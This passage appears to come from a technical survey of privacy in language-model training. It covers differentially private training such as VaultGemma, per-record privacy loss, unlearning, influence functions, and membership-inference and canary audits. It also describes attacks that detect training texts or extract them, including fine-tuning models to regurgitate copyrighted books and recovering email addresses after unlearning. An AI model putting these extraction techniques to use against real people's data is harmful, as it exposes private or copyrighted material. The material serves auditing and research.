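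VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. Google's team also compared VaultGemma with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
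| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

The gap is widest for general knowledge. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that can't learn much from any one sequence will miss facts that appear in only a few. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), looked at what the model writes when it hasn't learned the facts. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another language model to check each claim against the original.

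On 231 science articles, the original article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia had none of these articles when OpenAI trained it. On 124 articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below both other Gemma models. The automatic checker often disagreed with human annotators about whether the source supported a claim, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the models' ranking.

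Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to test how often a fact must appear in the data before a privately trained model learns it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. That threshold can't apply to private training in general, because VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. VaultGemma's very large dataset and batches probably explain the difference.

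Training VaultGemma also took a lot of computation. Counting repeats, it trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, while the usual recommendation for non-private models is 20 per parameter. By the standard estimate of training compute, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

More computation alone would not close the gap. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* finds that, for a fixed dataset and ε, extra computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the best model had only 114 million parameters. In the paper's example, training a private model with a billion parameters well requires data from a billion people and a looser ε of about 10. These estimates come from experiments on BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, but a refined version of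 the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

When Google released VaultGemma, its *vaultgemma 1b* model card described it as the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy, and no larger one seems to have appeared by December 2026. Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of private training at production scale in a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Research on scaling private training further uses much smaller models. In October, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) showed in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that a standard method for carrying a learning rate over from a small model to a large one fails in private training, because the noise grows with the width of the network and overwhelms the gradients. They proposed a correction and tested it on networks up to GPT-2.

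## Models trained without added noise: using the loss as a ranking

For language models trained without added noise, ε_i has no useful finite value. If a developer fixes the random seed and the order of the data, training is deterministic, and ε_i is infinite for any record that changes the weights.

Even if the seed is kept secret, ε_i can still be infinite. Programs generate their random numbers from a seed of limited length, often 32 or 64 bits, so training can produce only a finite list of models with the record and a finite list without it. If no model appears on both lists, the set S of all models on the first list has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, and ε_i is infinite at every δ below 1. This is a weakness of the definition more than a realistic attack, because nobody could run 2⁶⁴ trainings of a language model to compile these lists. Assuming perfectly random numbers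 doesn't give a usable value of ε_i either, because nobody knows the resulting distribution over billions of weights.

### Treating the seed as noise

One way around this is to assume a distribution. In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) trained small models on four datasets with many different seeds. They treated the variation between runs as Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and compared σ with the largest change that one record could cause. This gave a single ε for each dataset. For logistic regression, ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 with a theoretical limit on the largest change, and between 1.25 and 4.22 with a measured value. For neural networks, ε was above 40.

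These values are high even though changing the seed moved the weights much further than leaving out a record did. Distance is a poor guide when there are many weights, because an observer who knows the direction in which a record moves them can ignore the noise in all other directions. In a network with a million weights, noise of size σ in each one has a total length of about 1,000σ. A record that shifts the weights by 100σ moves them only a tenth as far as the noise does, but its shift-to-noise ratio r is 100. In the linear regression example, r = 2 was enough for an ε_i of 10.

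Hyland and Tople checked the Gaussian assumption and found no strong violation. However, they set δ to one over the square of the number of records, which is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a dataset of 50,000. No feasible number of training runs is enough to measure how often such rare outcomes happen. Their ε is a reasonable way to compare a record's effect with the seed's, but it isn't a privacy guarantee.

An auditor may not need a guarantee, though, because a correct ranking is enough to decide which texts to test first.

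### Predicting how long a record takes to unlearn

The main attempt to use per-instance losses in this way comes from research on machine unlearning, which removes a record's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. A simple method is to fine-tune the model on the remaining data until the record's influence fades. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a record's privacy loss predicts how long this takes.

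Their theory covers training with noise. Fine-tuning starts from a model that may differ from one retrained without the record, and the Rényi divergence between the two shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Earlier work used the worst-case privacy loss as the starting value. Sepahvand and colleagues replaced it with the record's own loss, using the theorem of Thudi and colleagues. The number of steps that is enough to reach a target divergence τ is then

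k = A · ln((B · P + C) / (τ − τ₀)).

P is the record's total Rényi loss, and A, B and C depend on the training procedure. The floor τ₀ is there because fine-tuning adds steps that were not part of the retrained model's training. When P is large, a record with a hundred times the Rényi loss needs only about 4.6A more steps.

For ordinary training, they estimated P as follows:

1. Save 35 evenly spaced checkpoints from one training run.
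2. Calculate the length of each example's gradient at every checkpoint.
3. Convert each length into a privacy loss per step, assuming Gaussian noise with σ of at most 0.1, although there was none.
4. Apply that loss to every step since the previous checkpoint, and add up the losses over the run.

The totals are meaningless as bounds because an auditor could get almost any number by choosing the assumed noise, σ. In the section on image classifiers, an example with a gradient of length 1 had a total order-2 loss of 1.7 after 10,000 steps with σ = 1. The same calculation gives about 900,000 with σ = 0.1 and about 100 million with σ = 0.01.

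The ranking of the examples changes much less than their losses do as the assumed noise σ varies. When a gradient's length g is large compared with σ, the order-2 loss of a step is close to g²/σ² minus a constant, so lowering σ further multiplies every example's total by about the same factor. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the rankings at σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.001 had a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.99 both between 0.001 and 0.0005 and between 0.0005 and 0.0001.

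This stability is convenient, but it also suggests that privacy theory contributes little to the ranking. With a small σ, the formula roughly adds up squared gradient lengths, which doesn't require any privacy theory. Sepahvand and colleagues compared the losses with five simpler scores and found that the average gradient length over the whole of training followed the losses most closely.

They tested the ranking on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using an image network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer, but no language model. In the main experiment, they formed five sets of 1,000 images, ranging from the lowest losses to the highest. For each set, they fine-tuned the model on the remaining images and measured how long it took to come within 5% of a model retrained without the set. They compared the models using accuracy on the removed images, a simple membership inference attack, and a test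 for traces of random noise planted in the images. Sets with higher losses took longer on all three measures, whether or not the original training had included noise.

Sepahvand and colleagues also compared the privacy loss with one of the five simpler scores as a predictor of unlearning time. This score, which earlier work had used, is the model's confidence in the correct label, averaged over training. They picked the 600, 1,000 and 2,000 hardest images by each measure. At every size, the images with the highest privacy losses took longer to unlearn than those with the lowest confidence. So the privacy loss contains some information that average confidence, which takes less compute, does not.

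Unlearning time probably also reflects memorisation. A model retrained without a set of easy images still classifies most of them correctly, so there is little to unlearn. If the images are hard, the original model may correctly classify many that the retrained one gets wrong, and that gap is the counterfactual memorisation of the set. In DP-SGD, the final model misclassified most of the images with the highest losses, but a model trained without clipping and noise can fit them.

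However, the evidence is for groups, while the theory is about single records and an auditor wants to find single texts. Sepahvand and colleagues also calculated a theoretical bound for whole sets, but it was roughly 600 million for each of the five, so it could not explain why some took longer than others.

### Adding the noise at deletion

A developer can get a valid ε for a single record without adding noise in training, by adding it after a deletion request. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, start from a deterministic training run and, after a request, run extra noisy steps on the remaining data. The certificate is based on comparing the result with what the same steps would produce if the record had never been in the data. Both outcomes are random with a known distribution, so ε is finite.

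The noise a record needs for a given ε is proportional to a running total that the program keeps for that record during training. At each step, the program adds the learning rate times the length of the record's gradient. For some losses, older contributions shrink over time.

The proof requires that a training step never moves two models further apart. This holds for smooth convex losses with a suitable step size, but not for neural networks in general. Random batches are also an obstacle to the proof, although a fixed cycle of batches is fine. Benarroch and colleagues avoid clipping because applying the same limit to every record would erase the differences they want to measure.

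They tested a version for noisy training on ridge regression, predicting distances in photographs of rooms from 38,400 image patches. At ε = 1, a uniform noise level high enough for every record was 11 times what the median record needed and at least twice what 98.9% of records needed. At ε = 0.1, the test error after deleting a record was 0.8 to 3.0 metres for most of the five representative records they studied, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres for a model trained privately from the start.

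This ε is of limited use in an audit because it applies to the new model released after the deletion. The deployed model has no added noise, so its own ε_i is still infinite. But the auditor can also use the running totals to rank examples by accumulated gradient length, and for convex models a proof connects this length to the noise that deletion requires.

Benarroch and colleagues also tried the exact leave-one-out formula for ridge regression, which assumes that training has converged. After 1,000 steps it gave an ε of about 4,000, and it became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. This suggests that similar formulas would work poorly on language models, which developers rarely train to convergence.

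### Influence functions on language models

An influence function uses the inverse Hessian to estimate how removing a record would change the model's weights, and therefore its loss on a chosen text. If that text is the record itself, the result is an estimate of self-influence. This estimates the shift caused by removing the record, but ε_i also depends on the amount of noise, which an influence function does not provide.

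Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-scoring training examples are the ones that taught the model something. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and looked at queries that only the model trained on those sentences got right. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was 30%, while a plain keyword search found them every time. For facts, it was at most 35%.

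Many of the other high-scoring examples were related to the query. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. An auditor who used these scores to find the document a model had copied a fact from would mostly get documents about the same subject.

Finding the source is also harder when several documents contain the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by one common method (TRAK) fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share found by another (EK-FAC) fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

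Following the whole training run can give much more accurate estimates. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fixed the seed and the data order, then calculated exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would carry through every later step. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters and removed random sets of 1% of the examples. Their predictions of the model's loss after retraining had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual loss, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

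That success has not extended to full pretraining runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used the same method on an 86-million-parameter model they trained from scratch. The calculation works backwards through training, and its values grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, no better than chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

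Even the accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. However, the same kinds of text had the strongest effects across runs.

This is a difficulty for ε_i because it compares all the runs that could have happened. A text may have mattered a lot in the run that produced the deployed model but very little on average across runs. However, Lee and colleagues measured each block's effect on arithmetic problems. A text's effect on the model's predictions of that same text may well be more stable, because training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability.

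Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, come closest to measuring something like ε_i in a large language model. They define a record's influence by how easily an observer could tell whether the model was trained on it, looking only at the model's behaviour on a chosen test question. Their score μ plays the same role as r in the linear regression section, except that it also has a sign. To avoid retraining, they compare the gradients of batches with and without the record at 100 checkpoints of a single run.

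They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, after adding 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. More than 60% of these were in the top 20% of examples by score, compared with 44% for a method that averages over checkpoints. Averaging can miss a record that has a large effect at only a few checkpoints. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole training runs, where a record can change the distribution of outcomes without changing the average.

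A list that puts 60% of the planted examples in the top fifth would save an auditor a lot of reading. The auditor couldn't use it to rule out the other texts, because μ is estimated from one run and one kind of question. The auditor would also have to know which behaviour to ask about.

### Unclipped gradients

The lack of noise alone rules out a finite bound, but ordinary training also breaks other assumptions that would matter even if the developer added noise. One is that each example's gradient is clipped. Without that cap, the record could have contributed an arbitrarily large amount to a run that the auditor never saw. Developers often clip the gradient of the whole batch to keep training stable, but one record could still in principle change the entire update, and enough noise to hide that would drown out everything the model learns.

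Leaving out clipping invalidates the bound but improves the ranking, because examples that would otherwise share the maximum loss get different losses. A third of the CIFAR-10 images shared that maximum when clipping was used.

### Adaptive optimisers

Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Suppose gradients are usually around 1 for one parameter and around 0.01 for another. A record that adds 0.001 to the batch gradient of each changes the first parameter's update by about 0.1% of a normal step and the second's by about 10%.

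If the developer adds noise to the gradients before passing them to Adam, Adam's rescaling is post-processing and the bound still holds. The ranking by gradient length becomes less reliable, however, because two gradients of equal length can move the model by very different amounts. An auditor can correct for much of this if the developer has saved Adam's running estimates. A record also affects later steps through these estimates, which is why Ilyas and Engstrom include them in their calculation.

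### Missing checkpoints

Outside auditors usually have only the final model, so they can't add up losses over the training run and have no bound. For images, Sepahvand and colleagues found that gradient lengths at a single checkpoint, even the last one, approximated the full ranking reasonably well. For language models, the final checkpoint may give nearly the opposite of the ranking the auditor wants.

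Yu, Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient of the usual training loss contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This factor is 50 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. A model that has memorised a phone number gives each digit a probability close to 1, so the number's gradient at the end of training is close to zero. A ranking by final gradient length would put the number near the bottom, below ordinary sentences that the model has not memorised.

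Without any checkpoints, the bound therefore no longer holds, and the ranking can fail too. Having only some of them is less serious, since Panda and colleagues got worse results with 60 or 80 checkpoints than with 100, but the method still worked.

### Filtering and deduplication

Developers filter their data before training, and whether a document gets through can depend on the other documents. Suppose a program keeps one page from every group of near-identical pages. If that page had never been in the collection, the program would have kept another from the group, and the model would have trained on almost the same text. Removing the page from the collection would therefore change the model very little, even if the page's gradient is large.

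If the program packs documents one after another into fixed-length sequences, removing one document also shifts the boundaries of the sequences that follow. The two training runs then differ in many sequences, while the accounting allows for a difference of only one. Small changes like this can also affect the ranking. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Panda and colleagues swapped the positions of two images in the training order, and the influence scores of the image at the earlier position changed a great deal.

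Filtering that depends on other records invalidates the bound for documents in the original collection, and it can make the ranking misleading when a removed document has a substitute. A bound for the filtered data can still be valid, but someone who wants to know what would have happened if their page had never been collected needs to include the filter in the comparison.

### Several training stages

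After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. If these later stages don't use a pretraining record in any way, they are post-processing and can't raise its ε_i, so both a bound and a ranking from pretraining remain valid. If the record's text appears again in a later stage, the developer has to add the privacy losses from each stage.

Later training stages can, however, make extraction an unreliable check on the ranking, because they change how easily a text can be extracted. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books and asked for the full text. On average, its answers matched only about 7% of a book's words in runs of five or more, and no run was longer than 26 words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand summaries of other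 books into the original passages. Some of the fine-tuned models reproduced 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data, with single runs of more than 460 words.

The 85–90% figure needs careful interpretation because it combines 100 attempts per passage and counts short matches. When the fine-tuning books were by a different author, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Even so, 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* appeared in the output in runs of more than 50 words, which can't be chance.

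The text must have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well for extracting *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. The researchers could also test Llama-3.1-405B before and after instruction training. It reproduced a lot of text before and very little after, but fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of it back.

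Personal data can come back in the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, taught six models of up to 4 billion parameters which email address belongs to which person, then trained them on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. Fine-tuning the models on their own guesses raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a controlled comparison, the same fine-tuning raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, but didn't raise it in one that hadn't. The effect was much weaker when the pairings were random, and after a procedure designed to make the model unlearn them.

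These results are also a reason for caution about Sepahvand and colleagues' unlearning experiments. To make their models forget, Li, Chen and colleagues more or less continued training them on other text, which left many addresses recoverable. An image model whose accuracy has returned to the level of a retrained one might still contain traces that a simple attack doesn't find. The theory rules this out only when the fine-tuning includes enough noise.

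### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model has a valid ε_i for a record, and the record affects the smaller model only through those outputs, the same bound holds for the smaller model because distillation is then post-processing. Often the smaller model also trains on the original texts, with the larger model supplying next-token probabilities. The record then also affects the smaller model directly, and the larger model's bound does not cover that effect.

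Distillation makes the ranking even less reliable. A record's gradient in the smaller model shows how that model would respond to training on the record directly, but not how much of the record the larger model memorised or how much of that it passed on. An auditor would have to rank the records using checkpoints of the larger model, then test which ones the smaller model can reproduce.

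## Retraining GPT-2 thousands of times: measuring the loss from outside

Researchers can measure a record's effect on a small language model directly by training many models with the record and many without it, then checking how well an observer can tell the two groups apart. This method requires no clipping, added noise or checkpoints, so it works for ordinary training, where the formulas in the previous section fail. But it gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss.

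Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of their paper from the first section. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design, of 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a public collection of web text.

### The likelihood-ratio attack on one record

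An attacker can't learn much from a text's loss under the target model alone. A stock phrase has a low loss under any model, and a list of part numbers has a high one. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) uses reference models to find out what loss to expect for a particular text, with and without training on it:

1. Take a pool of texts that includes the text in question, and train 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About 64 of these models have the text in their training data.
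2. Calculate the text's loss under all 128 models.
3. Fit one curve (usually a bell curve) to the losses from the models trained with the text, and another to the losses from the models trained without it.
4. Calculate the text's loss under the target model. Divide the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second.
5. Answer "it was in the training data" if this ratio exceeds a threshold, which the attacker chooses so as to flag only a small share (say 1%) of absent texts.

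The invented email in the first section had an average loss of 2.0 under models trained on it and 2.6 under the others, and its loss under the target was 2.1. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio is about 3.8, which is mild evidence that the target trained on the email. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the ratio is about 160,000.

The attack can use the same 128 models for every text in the pool, since each text is in about half of the training sets. This makes the method practical for millions of texts, but the rest of the training data also changes from one model to the next. A lower bound from this attack therefore holds for at least one of the datasets it averages over, but not necessarily for the one the developer used.

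### Success by model size and number of passes

Hayes and colleagues summarise the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The models in the table were trained for one pass over their data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter.

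| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

If all texts were equally exposed, an AUC of 0.7 would correspond to a shift-to-noise ratio r of about 0.74 and a best advantage of 29%. More reference models would hardly have helped. In tests on a 140-million-parameter model, training 256 reference models with each text instead of 128 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

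The table shows no clear trend with size, partly because the larger models also had more data. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack correctly flagged more texts in larger models. Training settings and chance probably matter too. The 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.678 after one pass in one experiment and 0.573 in another with a very different learning rate. That gap is larger than most of the differences in the table, so the table is weak evidence of how exposed a model of a given size is.

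Repeating the data has a much clearer effect. For a model with 44 million parameters, one pass through the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. Two passes through half the data, the same amount of training, gave 0.744. The smaller dataset explains little of this, because the AUC after the first of the two passes was only 0.628. With about 500,000 texts, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, and the attack was nearly perfect after 13.

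At the lowest false positive rates, however, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model did slightly worse after two passes than after one. Hayes and colleagues suspect that small differences between runs are the cause. An auditor looking for a few texts with very strong evidence would therefore learn little from an improvement in AUC.

### Which texts the attack picks out

Texts that a model sees late in training are easier to identify. For the 140-million-parameter model, the attacker's accuracy on the average text in a batch was close to chance for most of the training run and improved only towards the end. Later training seems to overwrite the traces of earlier texts. A developer who has kept the order of the data could use this to decide what to check first. But ε_i covers all possible orders, so it doesn't distinguish a text that came last in the actual run from one that came first.

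The texts that the attack identified most confidently tended to be longer and to contain more uncommon words and symbols outside the model's vocabulary. One would expect a model to predict such texts badly without training on them.

To test how stable the attacker's answers are, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models with 302 million parameters on one fixed dataset of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed for the batch order. They attacked all of them with the same 128 reference models. The AUC was 0.752 and barely changed between runs, but the answers for single texts changed a lot. At a false positive rate of 2%, the answers for about 18% of the texts in the training data were statistically indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. The share was 40% under a looser definition of instability, which covers texts that got a "yes" in roughly 27% to 73% of the runs.

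At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct identifications were for texts whose answers varied between training seeds like coin tosses. An auditor with one deployed model would be right about these texts partly by luck, because another seed might have led to the opposite answer.

The unstable texts can still have a large privacy loss, because an observer who says "yes" half the time when a text is present, and almost never when it is absent, has learned a lot. The published figures allow a rough calculation. Present and absent texts come from the same pool, so about 18% of the absent texts should be unstable too. The false positive rate across all absent texts is 2%, so for this group it can be at most 2/18, or about 11%. On average, these texts are at least 4.5 times as likely to get a "yes" when they are in the training data, which implies an average privacy loss of about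 1.5 or more.

The models in this experiment were trained on about a thirtieth of the data recommended for their size, which makes texts easier to identify, so the loss for a typical text in normal pretraining is probably smaller.

### Identifiable texts that nobody could extract

Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 texts with the highest attack scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were in the training data. For each text, they calculated the probability that the model would produce an exact match in the 50-token test. The highest probability was 0.67%, and most were below 10⁻⁴³.

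This list would be useful to an auditor who wants to know which texts identifiably influenced the model, though 287 of its entries would be wrong. It would be almost worthless for finding texts the model reproduces, which fits Che and colleagues' proof that memorisation scores do not always match what can be extracted.

The lack of correlation between a text's score and whether the model reproduces it is weaker evidence about large models. A small model that has seen each text once reproduces almost nothing, so no score could have predicted what it would reproduce. The two might be more closely related in a model that does reproduce some of its training data. Testing this with the same method would require training many reference models large enough to memorise whole passages.

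### From error rates to a lower bound

Rearranging the first section's limit on the true positive rate (TPR) for a given false positive rate (FPR) gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Exchanging the two datasets gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the auditor can use the larger one. Suppose an attacker says "yes" for 99% of present texts and 50% of absent ones. The first bound is about 0.7, but the second is about 3.9, because a "no" from this attacker is strong evidence that the text was absent.

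Auditors have to estimate these rates from a limited number of models, so the raw ratio can be badly wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of an attack with one true positive and no false positives. The ratio suggests an infinite privacy loss, even though two more trials could remove all the evidence. Auditors usually replace each estimate with a Clopper–Pearson confidence limit, taking the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are still reasonably consistent with the results.

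With the 128 reference models that Hayes and colleagues used, even a perfect attack on one record can only show that its ε_i is at least about 3. If the attacker is right about all 64 models trained with the record and all 64 trained without it, the 95% limits are 95.4% for the true positive rate and 4.6% for the false positive rate. These give a lower bound of ln(0.954/0.046), or about 3.0, even if the true ε_i is 300.

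The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. An auditor who tests many records also needs a stricter limit for each one, because otherwise about one in twenty could be wrong by chance. The table shows the best possible results, assuming a perfect attack and a negligible δ.

| Models trained with the record, and the same number without | Lower bound for one record | Lower bound when testing a million records |
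|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 66,000 | 10.0 | 8.3 |

Real attacks on pretrained models are far from perfect. Suppose an attack on a record has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, which implies a privacy loss of at least 2.3. With 64 models of each kind, a typical result would be six true positives and one false positive. The lower limit on the true positive rate is then about 4% and the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 7%, so the auditor can't show any privacy loss.

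An auditor who assumes that the losses follow bell curves can also estimate r from the same models, by dividing the difference between a text's two average losses by the standard deviation of the losses. With 64 models of each kind, the standard error is about 0.18, which is small enough to separate a text with r = 0.74 from one with r = 0. The estimate can be used to rank texts, but it is not a proven bound on ε_i, because ε_i at a small δ depends on outcomes too rare to measure with 128 models, and because the estimate uses only the model's loss on that text.

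*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the attack's scores still rank records meaningfully under realistic conditions, but that the ranking is least stable at the very top. An auditor could therefore use the scores to choose a broad group of texts for further tests, but should not rely on the hundred highest-ranked texts.

The same paper finds that earlier work overstated how often a "yes" from the attack is correct, particularly for models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. This is partly because experiments usually draw half of the candidate texts from the training data. If an attack flags 10% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't, 91% of its flags are correct when half of the candidates were in the data, but only 9% are correct when one in a hundred was. This matters more to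 a writer who suspects that a developer used their work than to the developer, who already knows what was in the data.

Pretraining a commercial language model 128 times would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to get a lower bound from fewer training runs.

### One training run with many coin flips

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, tested many records in a single training run instead of training many models to test one record. The auditor flips a fair coin for each of, say, 1,000 test records to decide whether to include it in the training data, and the developer then trains the model. The auditor scores all the test records, guesses that the highest-scoring were included and the lowest-scoring excluded, and makes no guess about the rest.

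If training is ε-differentially private (leaving δ aside), each guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

This is also how often answers are truthful in the coin-flipping survey from the first section. All the guesses concern the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor can still treat the total number of correct guesses as if each guess came from a separate survey answer, apart from a correction for δ. If 900 out of 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.0.

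They tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Accounting gave an upper bound of 4, and their audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 with access to all the intermediate models. Adding the test records reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

Some of the gap between 1.8 and 4 comes from the method. To show that ε is at least 4, an auditor has to guess correctly more than 98% of the time. Gaussian noise leaves the auditor unsure about many records, unlike the survey technique, which makes every answer equally uncertain. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) found that however carefully the auditor tunes the method, it can't give a tight bound even for a single release with Gaussian noise.

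The result is one number for the whole set of test records. Each record had only one coin flip, and a guess about it had an even chance of being right by luck, so the evidence comes entirely from the total number of correct guesses. If that total is too high, at least one test record must have a privacy loss above the bound in at least one of the possible datasets, but the auditor can't tell which record.

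### Planted records

The result of an audit depends heavily on which test records the auditor chooses. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed records that make it easy to detect whether a language model was trained on them. Each record is an ordinary text with an added token that hardly ever occurs in the training data. The model gives this token a very low probability before training on the record, so training on it even once can cause a noticeable change. The attacker needs only the finished model's loss on each record, not reference models or intermediate checkpoints.

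In a fine-tuned 500-million-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack detected 49.6% of the planted records at a false positive rate of 1%. The earlier method, which planted random tokens, detected 4.2%. Ignoring sampling error and δ, these rates correspond to lower bounds on ε of 3.9 and 1.4. For a model trained with DP-SGD and an upper bound of 4, the paper's best audit, which used the one-run method, gave a lower bound of about 1.

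Changing what the auditor planted raised the figure from 4.2% to 49.6%, while the real training texts stayed the same. Such a figure therefore can't be the ε_i of a real text. Developers who plant random tokens and detect few of them may also be wrong to conclude that their model memorises little.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues planted records that look more like real data. They had a language model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. These emails are unusual enough to have a detectable effect on a model trained on them, but coherent enough for that model to learn. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails together with 3,000 of these records, and held out another 3,000 for comparison.

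Their attack also needs no retrained reference models. It compares each planted record's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original model, which serves as the reference because it wasn't trained on the record. They report the result as μ, an estimate of the shift-to-noise ratio r. With 3,000 records on each side, the highest μ they can measure is 7.17, even if the attack makes no mistakes.

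Mitchell and colleagues found the high-temperature emails easier to detect than any alternative they tried, including random tokens, real emails and invented personal details. In some models trained with DP-SGD, only these emails gave a μ of 1.35 or more. The researchers call lower values insignificant, although for a single record μ = 1.35 would mean an ε_i of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Even among records that researchers designed themselves, the easiest to identify as training data were not the easiest to extract. Very high temperatures made membership easiest to detect, while moderate temperatures made it easiest to extract a record's last ten tokens from its first 50.

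Mitchell and colleagues also audited text that the fine-tuned model generated. They used the model to produce 100,000 emails, fine-tuned a second model on them, and found traces of the planted records in the second model. They could even reconstruct parts of the records, though the evidence was much weaker than in the first model. This kind of audit is useful when a developer plans to release generated data but keep the model private.

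Planting records has drawbacks. In the main experiment, each record appeared ten times, so the planted texts took up 6.4% of the training data. The resulting μ describes ten copies of a record, which may have far more influence than one. The developer also has to cooperate before training starts, so nobody can use this method on an existing model.

The strongest argument for planted records is that they are meant to be harder to protect than real ones, so if even these go undetected, most ordinary texts are probably safer. But a real text may be more exposed than anything the auditor thought to plant. Each new design so far has detected more than the last, which gives little reason to think that researchers have found the most exposed kind of record.

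### Auditing a finished model without retraining

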